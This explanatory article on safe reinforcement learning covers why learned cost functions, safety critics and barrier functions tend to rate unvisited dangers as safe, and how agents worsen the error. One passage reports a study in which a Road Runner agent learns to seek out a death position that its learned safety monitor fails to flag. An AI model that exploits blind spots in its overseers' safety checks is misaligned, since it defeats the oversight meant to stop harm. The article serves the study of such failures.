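# Why Learned Cost and Constraint Functions Call Unvisited Dangers Safe, and How the Bias Is Corrected

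## What is a learned cost function, and when is it too optimistic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how unsafe a state is, or how unsafe an action is in a given state. The cost function returns this number.

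The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the agent's problem as

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ over an episode, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget, the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. In both totals, the reward or cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later steps count less.

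The cost may be an indicator of unsafe states or a continuous function of the distance to the constraint boundary, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. The indicator is simpler, with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use it for catastrophic failures, end the episode at the first failure and leave out the discount. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.01 allows one failed episode in a hundred. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, set the budget at zero, which rules out every violation.

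### Where the cost comes from

Much of the theory takes the cost function as given, but for many tasks nobody can write a good one. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and everything else that passengers and other drivers would call dangerous, while keeping track of every vehicle and pedestrian nearby. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, add that the budget is often as hard to specify as the cost. Recognising a failure is usually much easier than describing in advance the conditions that cause it, as Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to be Safe* about robots that fall over or drop things. Developers therefore often fit the cost function to data.

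The most direct data is a violation signal, a sensor or simulator output that switches to 1 when something has gone wrong. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent learning online from this signal alone must fail a few times, so Srinivasan and colleagues collect their failures in a separate training environment where failing does little harm.

People can also supply the labels. Chirra and colleagues cut a recorded trajectory into segments and ask an evaluator to label a segment "unsafe" if it contains at least one unsafe state. Low and Kumar use a single safe-or-unsafe label for a whole trajectory, which takes less effort to collect, but the learning algorithm then has to infer which step was at fault. *OSIL* (2026) fits a cost model that assigns a higher cost to trajectories somebody has marked as non-preferred than to the trajectories they are compared with.

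Human interventions are a less explicit kind of label. When a supervisor takes over, the moments just before are evidence of danger. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) describes a method that averages the policy's uncertainty over the moments before human corrections and uses the average as the limit for safe operation. But interventions also keep violations out of the data. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a supervisor halts a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is technically safe, although inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle a moment later.

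Finally, an algorithm can infer the constraint from demonstrations that developers assume to be safe, by looking at what the demonstrators avoided. Low and Kumar object that this approach needs demonstrations that are safe and close to optimal, and that such data is hard to get.

### Classifiers, critics and barrier functions

The term "learned cost function" covers functions that measure different things. One kind is a per-state classifier, which classifies each moment separately. In the system of Chirra and colleagues, a neural network estimates the probability that a state and action are safe, and the cost is 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. This cost does not take later states into account, so a robot one step from a drop and moving towards it has cost 0 until it falls.

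A cost critic estimates what will happen afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues define theirs by a recursive equation. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 if not. Then

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that the policy marches straight off an edge. The critic's value is 1 at the fall, 0.9 one step before it and 0.81 two steps before, so the warning fades with distance but arrives in time to be useful. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their critic as a filter. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold; otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times.

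Some critics estimate the worst future violation instead of the sum. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train such a critic and call a state feasible if at least one policy could avoid violations from there on. The halted robot in the example from Xue and colleagues is in a safe but infeasible state, which a perfect per-state classifier would label safe.

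Barrier functions come from control theory. In the survey by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*, the safe set consists of all states $x$ where a function $h(x)$ is zero or more. The function counts as a control barrier function if in every state some action satisfies

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes over time and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe set $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero and $h$ may not fall at all, so a system that obeys the condition never leaves the set. A safety filter takes the action that some other controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that meets the condition.

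Ames and colleagues prove that this works for the set that $h$ describes. But if $h$ is a neural network that is positive over a dangerous region, the filter will keep the system inside the wrong set. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train a network to be positive on states labelled safe and negative on states labelled unsafe. In one test, where an agent steers around a circular obstacle, they leave out a ring of states just beyond the obstacle's edge, so even with labelled data, the position of the boundary depends on how the network fills the gap. Other methods, according to *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), learn barrier-like functions from demonstrations without safety labels.

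### A platform with two ledges

For example, a robot might work on a raised platform with sheer drops on its west and east sides. Its log holds 10,000 visits to places on the platform, each labeled safe or unsafe. Only 100 visits, or 1%, are labeled unsafe, and all of them were to the west ledge. The robot has never been to the east ledge.

A classifier that returns "safe" for every input is right about 9,900 of the 10,000 visits, so it is useless despite its 99% accuracy. A better classifier might learn the west ledge perfectly and reach 100%, but it would get the same score whether it labelled the east ledge safe or unsafe, because the log has no visits to the east ledge. Holding back part of the log as a test set does not help, since the test set has no visits there either.

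Violations can be much rarer than 1%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that a trained simulated humanoid failed once in every 110,000 episodes; at that rate, 300,000 episodes would yield about three failures to train a classifier on. Xue and colleagues study a case where the main dataset has no unsafe examples (training examples labelled as violations) and a supplementary set has at most 100. Common benchmarks have a much higher proportion of violations, so results on them come from learners trained on many unsafe examples. Keswani and colleagues wanted to train on violation-free trajectories from three locomotion tasks in DSRL, a standard collection of logged data, and found that these made up less than 3% of each dataset.

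### Optimistic extrapolation

Let $C(s,a)$ be the true cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat C(s,a)$ the learned estimate. Optimistic extrapolation occurs at $(s,a)$ when the training data does not cover that pair and $\hat C(s,a)<C(s,a)$. For a cost critic, the same definition applies to the total future cost. A barrier function errs in the opposite direction, by assigning a positive value to an unsafe state that the data does not cover.

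The platform shows why the first condition matters. Chirra and colleagues work out what their classifier would converge to with ideal training. The estimated probability that a state and action are safe is

$$p(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the pair turns up in segments labelled safe and unsafe. If each visit is its own segment, $p$ is 0 at the west ledge and 1 in the middle of the platform. At the east ledge it is zero divided by zero. The data gives no answer, yet a neural network returns a number anyway, and after training on labels that are nearly all "safe" the number tends to be a low cost.

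Their analysis also gives a safety guarantee, provided that every state appears in the feedback data. An unsafe state always makes its segment unsafe, so the ideal classifier can mistake a safe state for an unsafe one but never the reverse. Any policy that stays within budget on the learned cost therefore stays within budget on the true cost. The east ledge is missing from the feedback data, so the guarantee does not hold in that example.

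"No support" needs a careful definition when states are continuous, because the robot never stands in exactly the same spot twice. Chirra and colleagues group similar states into cells and call a state novel if its cell is empty. The result depends on the chosen cell size. With large cells, the east ledge might share a cell with the safe floor beside it and count as familiar. The data can also cover a state but not a dangerous action there. For example, the robot may have stood a metre from the east edge a hundred times without ever driving towards it.

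Three other faults can also send the robot over the edge, and each calls for a different repair.

One is a wrongly specified cost. If the engineers forgot the east drop and wrote a rule that penalizes only the west one, the east drop will be labeled wrongly. Sending the robot east would add more examples marked "safe" to the log, and the learned function would reproduce the mistake.

A wrong prediction of the next state can also make a danger look safe. A planner might expect a robot to brake before a drop when it will actually slide over the edge, even if the cost function labels the drop correctly. Several systems handle errors in cost and dynamics separately. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) treats the dynamics and the 0/1 cost as two unknown functions to learn, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the cost its own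 uncertainty estimate. A cost critic combines the two kinds of error because its value depends on both the cost labels and the transitions. Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the estimated danger of an infeasible state. The bound drops as the error of their dynamics model grows, so a poor model can make a state look safer than it is even when the cost function is correct.

A learned cost function can also make ordinary errors on familiar states. Keswani and colleagues compared their critic's classifications with what happened in test runs on three tasks. Of the steps followed by a violation, 12.5% to 25.7% involved an action the critic had classified as feasible. Those rates are high, but they do not measure optimistic extrapolation. The training data contained violations, and the count does not separate familiar states from new ones. It also treats a step as unsafe if a violation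 comes anywhere later in the episode, so some of the counted errors are due to the policy's later actions. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes a critic trained on sparse labels for simulated highway driving. The critic assigned the cost to the final unsafe configuration and almost none to states where the car was already dangerously close to others, even though a car normally passes through such states before a collision. Gao and colleagues trace a further bias to noise. An algorithm that repeatedly picks the lowest of several noisy cost estimates will on average pick one that is too low, however much data it has.

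### Missed dangers and false alarms

With a 0/1 cost, a learned function can make two kinds of error. A missed danger is an unsafe state labeled safe, and a false alarm is a safe state labeled unsafe. The literature has no settled names for these errors. Luo (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calls a dangerous situation without an alert a false negative, because the warning system is meant to detect danger. Keswani and colleagues call the same error a false positive, because "positive" means feasible in their tables.

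A false alarm in the middle of the platform makes the robot take a detour, but a missed danger at the east ledge destroys it. Gao and colleagues argue that the way agents choose actions widens this difference. When the estimated cost of a rewarding but unsafe action is too low, the agent selects it, and the low estimate then spreads to the states that lead there. An estimate that is too high spreads less, since the agent mostly avoids the action.

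A classifier that misses every danger can have higher accuracy than one that catches them all. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logged visits are unsafe. A classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. A second classifier that flags 300 visits, including all 100 unsafe ones, raises 200 false alarms and is 98% accurate. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) uses two other measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of dangers that a classifier catches, which is 0% for the first classifier and 100% for the second. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, which is one in three for the second. Both measures describe only the places in the log.

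False alarms are still a problem, because a function that labels the whole platform unsafe has perfect recall but never lets the robot move. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, the critic classified the chosen action as infeasible on 9% to 32% of the safe steps, depending on the task. A false alarm can also last longer than a missed danger. A robot that avoids a harmless spot never collects the label that would correct the error, whereas a fall from the east ledge would add an unsafe example to the log.

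## Why are unvisited dangers predicted to be safe?

A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows with the gap between its outputs and the labels in its data. The robot never visited the east ledge, so the loss on the platform log, like accuracy, does not depend on the classifier's output there. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that the networks that fit a training set as well as possible can even include some with arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

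The output at the east ledge therefore depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights, and on gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a large network could in principle compute almost any function outside its data, but gradient descent arrives at only some of them. Researchers have found that some networks return nearly the same constant for all unfamiliar inputs, while others continue in a straight line from the edge of the data.

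*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives an early example of the harm caused by treating unvisited dangers as safe, in agents that infer a reward from expert demonstrations. If the expert never visits unsafe states, the demonstrations contain no examples of them. In one test, the learned reward was high only at the goal and was nearly the same in unsafe states as in neighbouring ones. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps.

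### The best constant prediction

Suppose a classifier had to return the same probability of danger, $p$, for every place on the platform. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ for an unsafe example and $-\log(1-p)$ for a safe one. If a share $q$ of the examples is unsafe, the average loss is

$$L(p)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its slope is

$$L'(p)=-\frac{q}{p}+\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

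The slope is zero when $q(1-p)=(1-q)p$, which simplifies to $p=q$. It is negative when $p<q$ and positive when $p>q$, so the best constant prediction is $q$, the share of unsafe labels.

In the platform log that share is 0.01. Predicting 0.01 everywhere gives an average loss of 0.056 (with natural logarithms), whereas predicting one half everywhere gives 0.693, about twelve times as much. A network that defaults to 0.01 at the east ledge labels it safe at any threshold above 1%, and the usual threshold is 50%.

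Squared error gives the same number because the best constant under that loss is the average label. The constant is higher for a cost critic because the steps before a fall also have a cost. With a discount of 0.9, the values along one run to the edge add up to at most $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If each of the 100 unsafe visits ended an episode, the critic's average target would be at most 0.1, which is still low for a place where the robot is about to fall.

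If the log contains no unsafe examples, $q$ is zero and the loss approaches zero as $p$ does. A classifier can then fit the log perfectly while ignoring its input. Xue and colleagues describe this situation, in which existing methods often treat the data as uniformly safe.

### Evidence that networks revert to the constant

The derivation gives the value of the constant, but it does not show that a network will predict it. The evidence for that comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They hypothesise that, for high-dimensional inputs such as images, predictions tend towards the best constant prediction as the inputs move further out of distribution.

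They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They then tested the networks on inputs that differed from the training data, including corrupted or blurred photographs, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, skin images from patients in another country, and reviews by other customers. They used three losses: cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting the reward of each possible answer, and a Gaussian likelihood loss for regression, where the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation.

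Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a second, simpler model to tell its inputs from the training inputs. Their score is the average probability that this model gives to the correct answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. They also measured the distance between the original network's predictions and the best constant prediction. This distance shrank as the score rose, across the losses, types of input and network architectures they tested.

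The paper acknowledges that a test set made up of one familiar kind of input can score high even though the network handles it well, because such a set is easy to tell from the full training set. The distance measure is also informative only when the sets have roughly the same mix of labels. The platform does not meet that condition, since 1% of the logged visits are unsafe and every visit to the east ledge would be unsafe.

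When most classifiers revert to the base rate, their predictions look uncertain. A network trained on ten equally common objects, for example, falls back on a probability of 10% for each. But a cost classifier trained on the platform log falls back on 99% safe, so its output at the east ledge would look as confident as its output in the middle of the platform. An operator watching for uncertain predictions would see nothing unusual.

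Another experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much the default affects decisions. An agent could name the object in an image or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One agent used a network that predicted the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the network's best constant predictions are $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ for every answer and 0 for abstaining, so an agent that relies on them abstains. This agent did abstain more often as the images became noisier. An agent using a standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. A cost classifier trained on few unsafe examples resembles the standard classifier, because its default is to carry on. Developers can change the constant by weighting the examples, which a later section covers.

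### How the bias terms take over

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, a set of numbers that stays the same for every input. Kang and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar inputs align less well with the weights than those of training inputs do, so the product is smaller. The next layer then receives a weaker signal, and the effect grows from layer to layer. The final output comes mostly from the biases and is close to the best constant, the single prediction that would minimize average loss on the training data.

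A single output layer illustrates the effect. Let the log-odds of danger be $z=w\cdot\phi+b$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. The probability of danger is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a bias of −4.6 alone gives about 1%. Suppose the features at the west ledge contribute $w\cdot\phi=9$. Then $z$ is 4.4 and the probability is about 99%. If the east ledge produces features in the same direction but a tenth of the size, they contribute only 0.9, so $z$ is −3.7 and the probability is about 2.4%. The slight resemblance to the west ledge raises the predicted danger, but not enough to offset the negative bias.

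Kang and colleagues checked each part of this account on rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the distortion increased, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and a smaller part of the features lay in the directions that the weights respond to. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They found similar trends in a larger image network, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

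Their theory does not establish the prediction of 0.01 for a cost classifier trained on a log with strong class imbalance. In a simplified network, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the best constant if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. On the platform, the closest examples lie on either side of the west ledge's border, and perhaps half of them are unsafe. In that case the bias would be near zero and the default near one half. Practical training differs from the simplified setting in several ways, so the theory does not refute the prediction either.

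The paper also reports two cases where reversion fails. Adversarial inputs, which an algorithm alters slightly to cause errors, pushed a digit classifier's predictions further from the constant than ordinary digits did, and their features were larger than normal. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

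In both cases, an unfamiliar input strongly activates a familiar feature. The same could happen at the east ledge. If the robot's camera shows the same sudden drop as in the west, the classifier may well label it dangerous. If the east drop is behind a low hedge, the image may barely activate the learned features.

### From image classifiers to cost functions

Kang and colleagues tested networks on images and text, and none was a cost classifier, so applying their result to cost classifiers is an inference. A direct test would involve training cost classifiers on logs with few violations and tracking the predicted cost as states become less familiar. Nobody appears to have published such a test, but related work provides some evidence.

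The closest test on a learned judgement of quality is *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). It covers question-answering language models and reward models, which predict how good an answer is. The experiments changed only the supervision on the unfamiliar examples in the training data. On unfamiliar questions, each model's predictions approached what it had learned from those examples. For one model this was an even spread over all the answers, and for another it was an even split between two of them. So the default prediction may depend more on the labels of the odd examples in a log than on the average of all its labels. If the robot had visited only a few strange-looking places and fallen at each of them, its classifier might treat strangeness itself as a sign of danger.

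*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports the result expected from optimistic extrapolation. Its baseline methods asked a person for labels only at states the agent had visited. The agent rarely visited unsafe states during training, so the reward models did not learn to recognise them, and the agent often crashed in deployment. The experiment did not examine how the networks arrived at their outputs, so reversion to a constant is only one of several explanations that fit.

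In robotics, a safety filter can also miss a danger because it relies on a wrong prediction of what will happen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters that use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In one example, the training images never showed a simulated car entering a rectangular danger zone. When the world model predicted a route into the zone, the car in the prediction jumped back to a safe position. The filter assessed that predicted position, so even a perfect classifier would not have detected the danger.

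In another of their tests, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that never touched the obstacle and 50 random ones that sometimes did. A filter that did not account for the world model's uncertainty labelled unsafe states safe. Seo and colleagues attribute these errors to the world model's predictions, so the result is evidence for missed dangers but not for reversion. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how the same kind of error can delay a filter's interventions.

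### Networks that continue a straight line

The opposing evidence comes mainly from networks built with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the function the network computes is made of straight pieces. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on several curved functions and found that, outside the training range, the predictions became straight almost immediately along any line leading away from the origin. A linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation. They also proved that the predictions of wide two-layer networks converge to a straight line along these directions.

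Ziomek and colleagues show that a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps its outputs bounded, however far the input is from the data. Without normalisation, some training sets cause very wide ReLU networks to produce outputs that increase without limit. In their tests on simple curves, standard networks continued the trend at the edge of the training range, while those with a normalisation layer soon levelled off. However, a bounded output could level off at a high or low cost and need not be close to the label share.

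ReLU classifiers can also make extreme predictions far from the training data, even though their probabilities cannot exceed 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that as almost any input is scaled up without limit, the probability that a ReLU classifier gives to one of the classes approaches 1. A cost classifier's predicted probability of danger would therefore approach 0 or 1 rather than 0.01. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values cannot, which helps explain why Kang and colleagues saw different behaviour on images. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored points. Far from the data, these networks give every class the same probability, so a safe-or-unsafe classifier of this type would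 return one half.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, expect networks to extrapolate in straight lines when their outputs are unbounded, their inputs are low-dimensional and they use no normalisation. They expect networks to revert to a constant when inputs are high-dimensional and the architecture keeps outputs bounded. The theorem of Hein and colleagues shows, however, that turning outputs into probabilities does not by itself produce the constant. For robots, Rocha and Dutra's distinction suggests that a cost function is more likely to extrapolate in a straight line if its inputs are position and speed, and more likely to revert to a constant if they are camera images.

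Rocha and colleagues illustrate straight-line extrapolation with networks trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that continues the slope at $x=3$ predicts about $6x-9$ beyond it, or 27 at $x=6$, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, predicted about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the true value is 40,000. If $x$ were a vehicle's speed and the cost were the energy of a crash, which grows with the square of speed, all three networks would underestimate the danger of speeds well above those in the data, even though each had learned that cost rises with speed.

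Straight-line networks extrapolate correctly in some cases. Rocha and colleagues give two conditions: the network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must include every point where that function changes direction. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data covers only three, the network will not produce the other forty-seven. The east ledge presents the same problem. A ReLU network could represent a cost that stays at zero across the floor and climbs steeply at the edge, but the log doesn't include the climb. Neither more visits to the west side nor a larger network would reveal it.

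### A line that errs towards caution

Straight-line extrapolation can underestimate or overestimate the cost, depending on the slope where the data ends. Suppose the platform is 20 metres wide, $x$ is the distance from the west edge, and the log stops at $x=12$. The first and last metres are the unsafe ledges.

A classifier whose log-odds of danger are $z=1-x$ labels every logged visit correctly, since $z$ is positive only within a metre of the west edge. But $z$ keeps falling beyond the range of the logged visits. At $x=19.5$, on the east ledge, $z$ is −18.5 and the predicted probability of danger is about one in a hundred million, whereas reversion would have given 1%.

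Now suppose that the log records a cost between 0 and 1 instead of two labels, and that there is gravel on the floor between 10 and 12 metres. The gravel gets rougher towards the east, so the recorded cost climbs from 0 to 0.2. Leaving the west ledge aside, a single ReLU unit fits the log exactly:

$$\hat C(x)=0.1\,\max(0,\,x-10)$$

The gravel and the log both end at 12 metres, and the floor beyond is smooth and safe as far as the ledge, but the learned function keeps rising. At $x=16$ it returns 0.6, although the true cost is 0. With a limit of 0.5, it rules out everything east of 15 metres, including four metres of safe floor. It also returns 0.95 at $x=19.5$, which keeps the robot off the east ledge, but only by luck, because the gravel has nothing to do with the drop. A network that reverted to the average cost in this log would return a few hundredths at both places, which is nearly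 right for the floor but far too low for the ledge.

### When to expect optimism

For a 0/1 cost and a log with few violations, constant and straight-line extrapolation both usually predict a low cost for unvisited dangers. The constant is low because unsafe labels are rare. The line tends to be flat or falling at the edge of the data because the last states before an unvisited danger are all labelled safe, and no term in the loss raises the output there. This is especially likely when a supervisor stops the robot in time, since the log then ends in safe labels right next to the danger.

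The share of unsafe examples in the training data matters most if the network reverts to that share on unfamiliar states. It then labels those states safe if the share is below the decision threshold and unsafe if it is above. With 60% unsafe examples and a threshold of one half, for example, it would label every unfamiliar state unsafe. A cost function that looks cautious on a benchmark full of violations may therefore start labeling unfamiliar states safe when developers retrain it on a log from normal operation, where violations are rare.

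Graded costs are more likely to give some warning, provided that they rise towards the danger within the data and the network continues the trend. A cost based on the distance to an obstacle rises this way, but a label that changes only on contact does not. The warning can still be too weak if the true cost rises more and more steeply, as in the crash example. Resemblance to a known danger also helps, so an unvisited cliff that looks like a visited one is a smaller problem than a new kind of hazard.

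The harm done by the low default depends on why the robot never visited a place. If it missed the east side by chance, and dangers there are as rare as in the log, then 0.01 is a reasonable average and is wrong only at the few dangerous places. But if its operators kept it away because they knew about the drop, the unvisited places are more dangerous than the visited ones, and 0.01 is too low even as an average. An agent that seeks out places with a low predicted cost adds another source of error.

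## How does a learning agent make the error worse?

The platform log is fixed, but most agents keep learning while the cost function is in use. The function affects how the agent behaves, which determines the states it visits next and the new labels the function can learn from. This loop can enlarge the error in three ways. An agent searching for reward runs into states that the function wrongly labels safe. As it gets better at avoiding danger, it produces fewer unsafe examples. It also tends to choose actions whose cost the function underestimates.

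### Searching for reward finds the gaps

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games while a person watched every frame. Whenever an agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, an image-classifying network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

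Deaths in Atari games do no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the player's bird. The overseer needed no skill at the games because a correction at the last moment can avert each of these. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

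Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid missing dangers. In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well.

Road Runner was harder because the game rewards some deaths. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate very low at first, but after 16 million frames the rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual way of dying, but the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it.

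The agent didn't need to know anything about the Blocker to find this corner. Suppose once in a million frames, random exploration reaches a danger that the Blocker misses. A test on 20,000 frames has about a 2% chance of including it, but an agent that plays 16 million frames will reach it about 16 times. If dying there earns points, each visit makes the policy more likely to return, and the rate soon rises far above one in a million. A low error rate on frames from early in training is therefore weak evidence about the error rate later.

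After the failure, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames, compared with 5,000 without oversight. Because better labels on the same frames removed 95% of the deaths, much of the failure came from mislabelling rather than optimistic extrapolation. Poor coverage is a likely cause of the remaining deaths, since deaths in Road Runner were more varied than the catastrophes in the other games, but some wrong labels may also have survived the check.

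An agent's search does not always find a gap in the classifier. Saunders and colleagues applied the Pong Blocker to several other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every attempt. The catastrophe in Pong depends on one simple visual feature, the paddle's height, so the Blocker had probably learned the whole rule. On the platform, how dangerous the search is depends on where the reward is. If the robot earns points for collecting parcels and some lie on the east ledge, training will push it towards the one place where its classifier is wrong.

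### Success leaves fewer unsafe examples

A classifier needs a certain number of unsafe examples, and a person who watches the agent has to wait for them to occur. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total time $C$ that this takes as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

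Collecting the examples took this little time because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken $0.8\times100{,}000\times120=9.6$ million seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, even though the classifier only had to learn where the bottom of the screen is.

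Dangers that are hard to reach have the same effect. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to oversee it for at least a year, or two and a half years at the pace of the Pong overseer. An agent that learns faster can even increase this labour, because it stops making mistakes sooner. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or calling the overseer only when the agent nears unfamiliar territory.

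As the agent gets better at avoiding catastrophes, unsafe examples become harder to collect and also make up a smaller share of the labels. In the first four hours of Pong, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Later it was one in 100,000. If developers retrain a classifier on the later data alone, and it falls back on the overall share of unsafe labels when an input is unfamiliar, its default estimate of danger in unvisited places will be about 600 times lower than before.

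### Forgetting dangers already met

Neural networks can also lose what they have learned about a danger, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on new data changes the weights that encoded the danger, and nothing restores them if examples of it no longer appear in the training data.

Saunders and colleagues saw this in agents that received penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents still caused them, at a low rate that did not appear to fall to zero.

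To find the reason, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was there to stop it. During normal training, it made 0.012 attempts per episode. Some of these might have been accidents of random action selection, but the rate was higher, at 0.079, when the agent always took its most probable action. With learning switched off, the two rates fell to 0.003 and zero respectively, so continued training was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

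*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Such a network learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that discards the oldest when it is full. If one step in 100,000 is a catastrophe, a buffer of a million steps contains about ten, and a random training batch of 32 steps includes one about once in 3,000 batches. If the agent avoids the danger for a million steps, the buffer contains no examples of it, and the policy can drift back toward the danger.

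The simplest test is a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player moves left or right on a hill that slopes up to the right. The reward at each turn equals the player's position, between 0 and 1, and the player falls and dies if it goes past either end. A good policy moves right when the player is low on the hill and left when the right edge is close. The network learned to do this quickly, but with further training it came to always move right, because the reward rises all the way to the edge.

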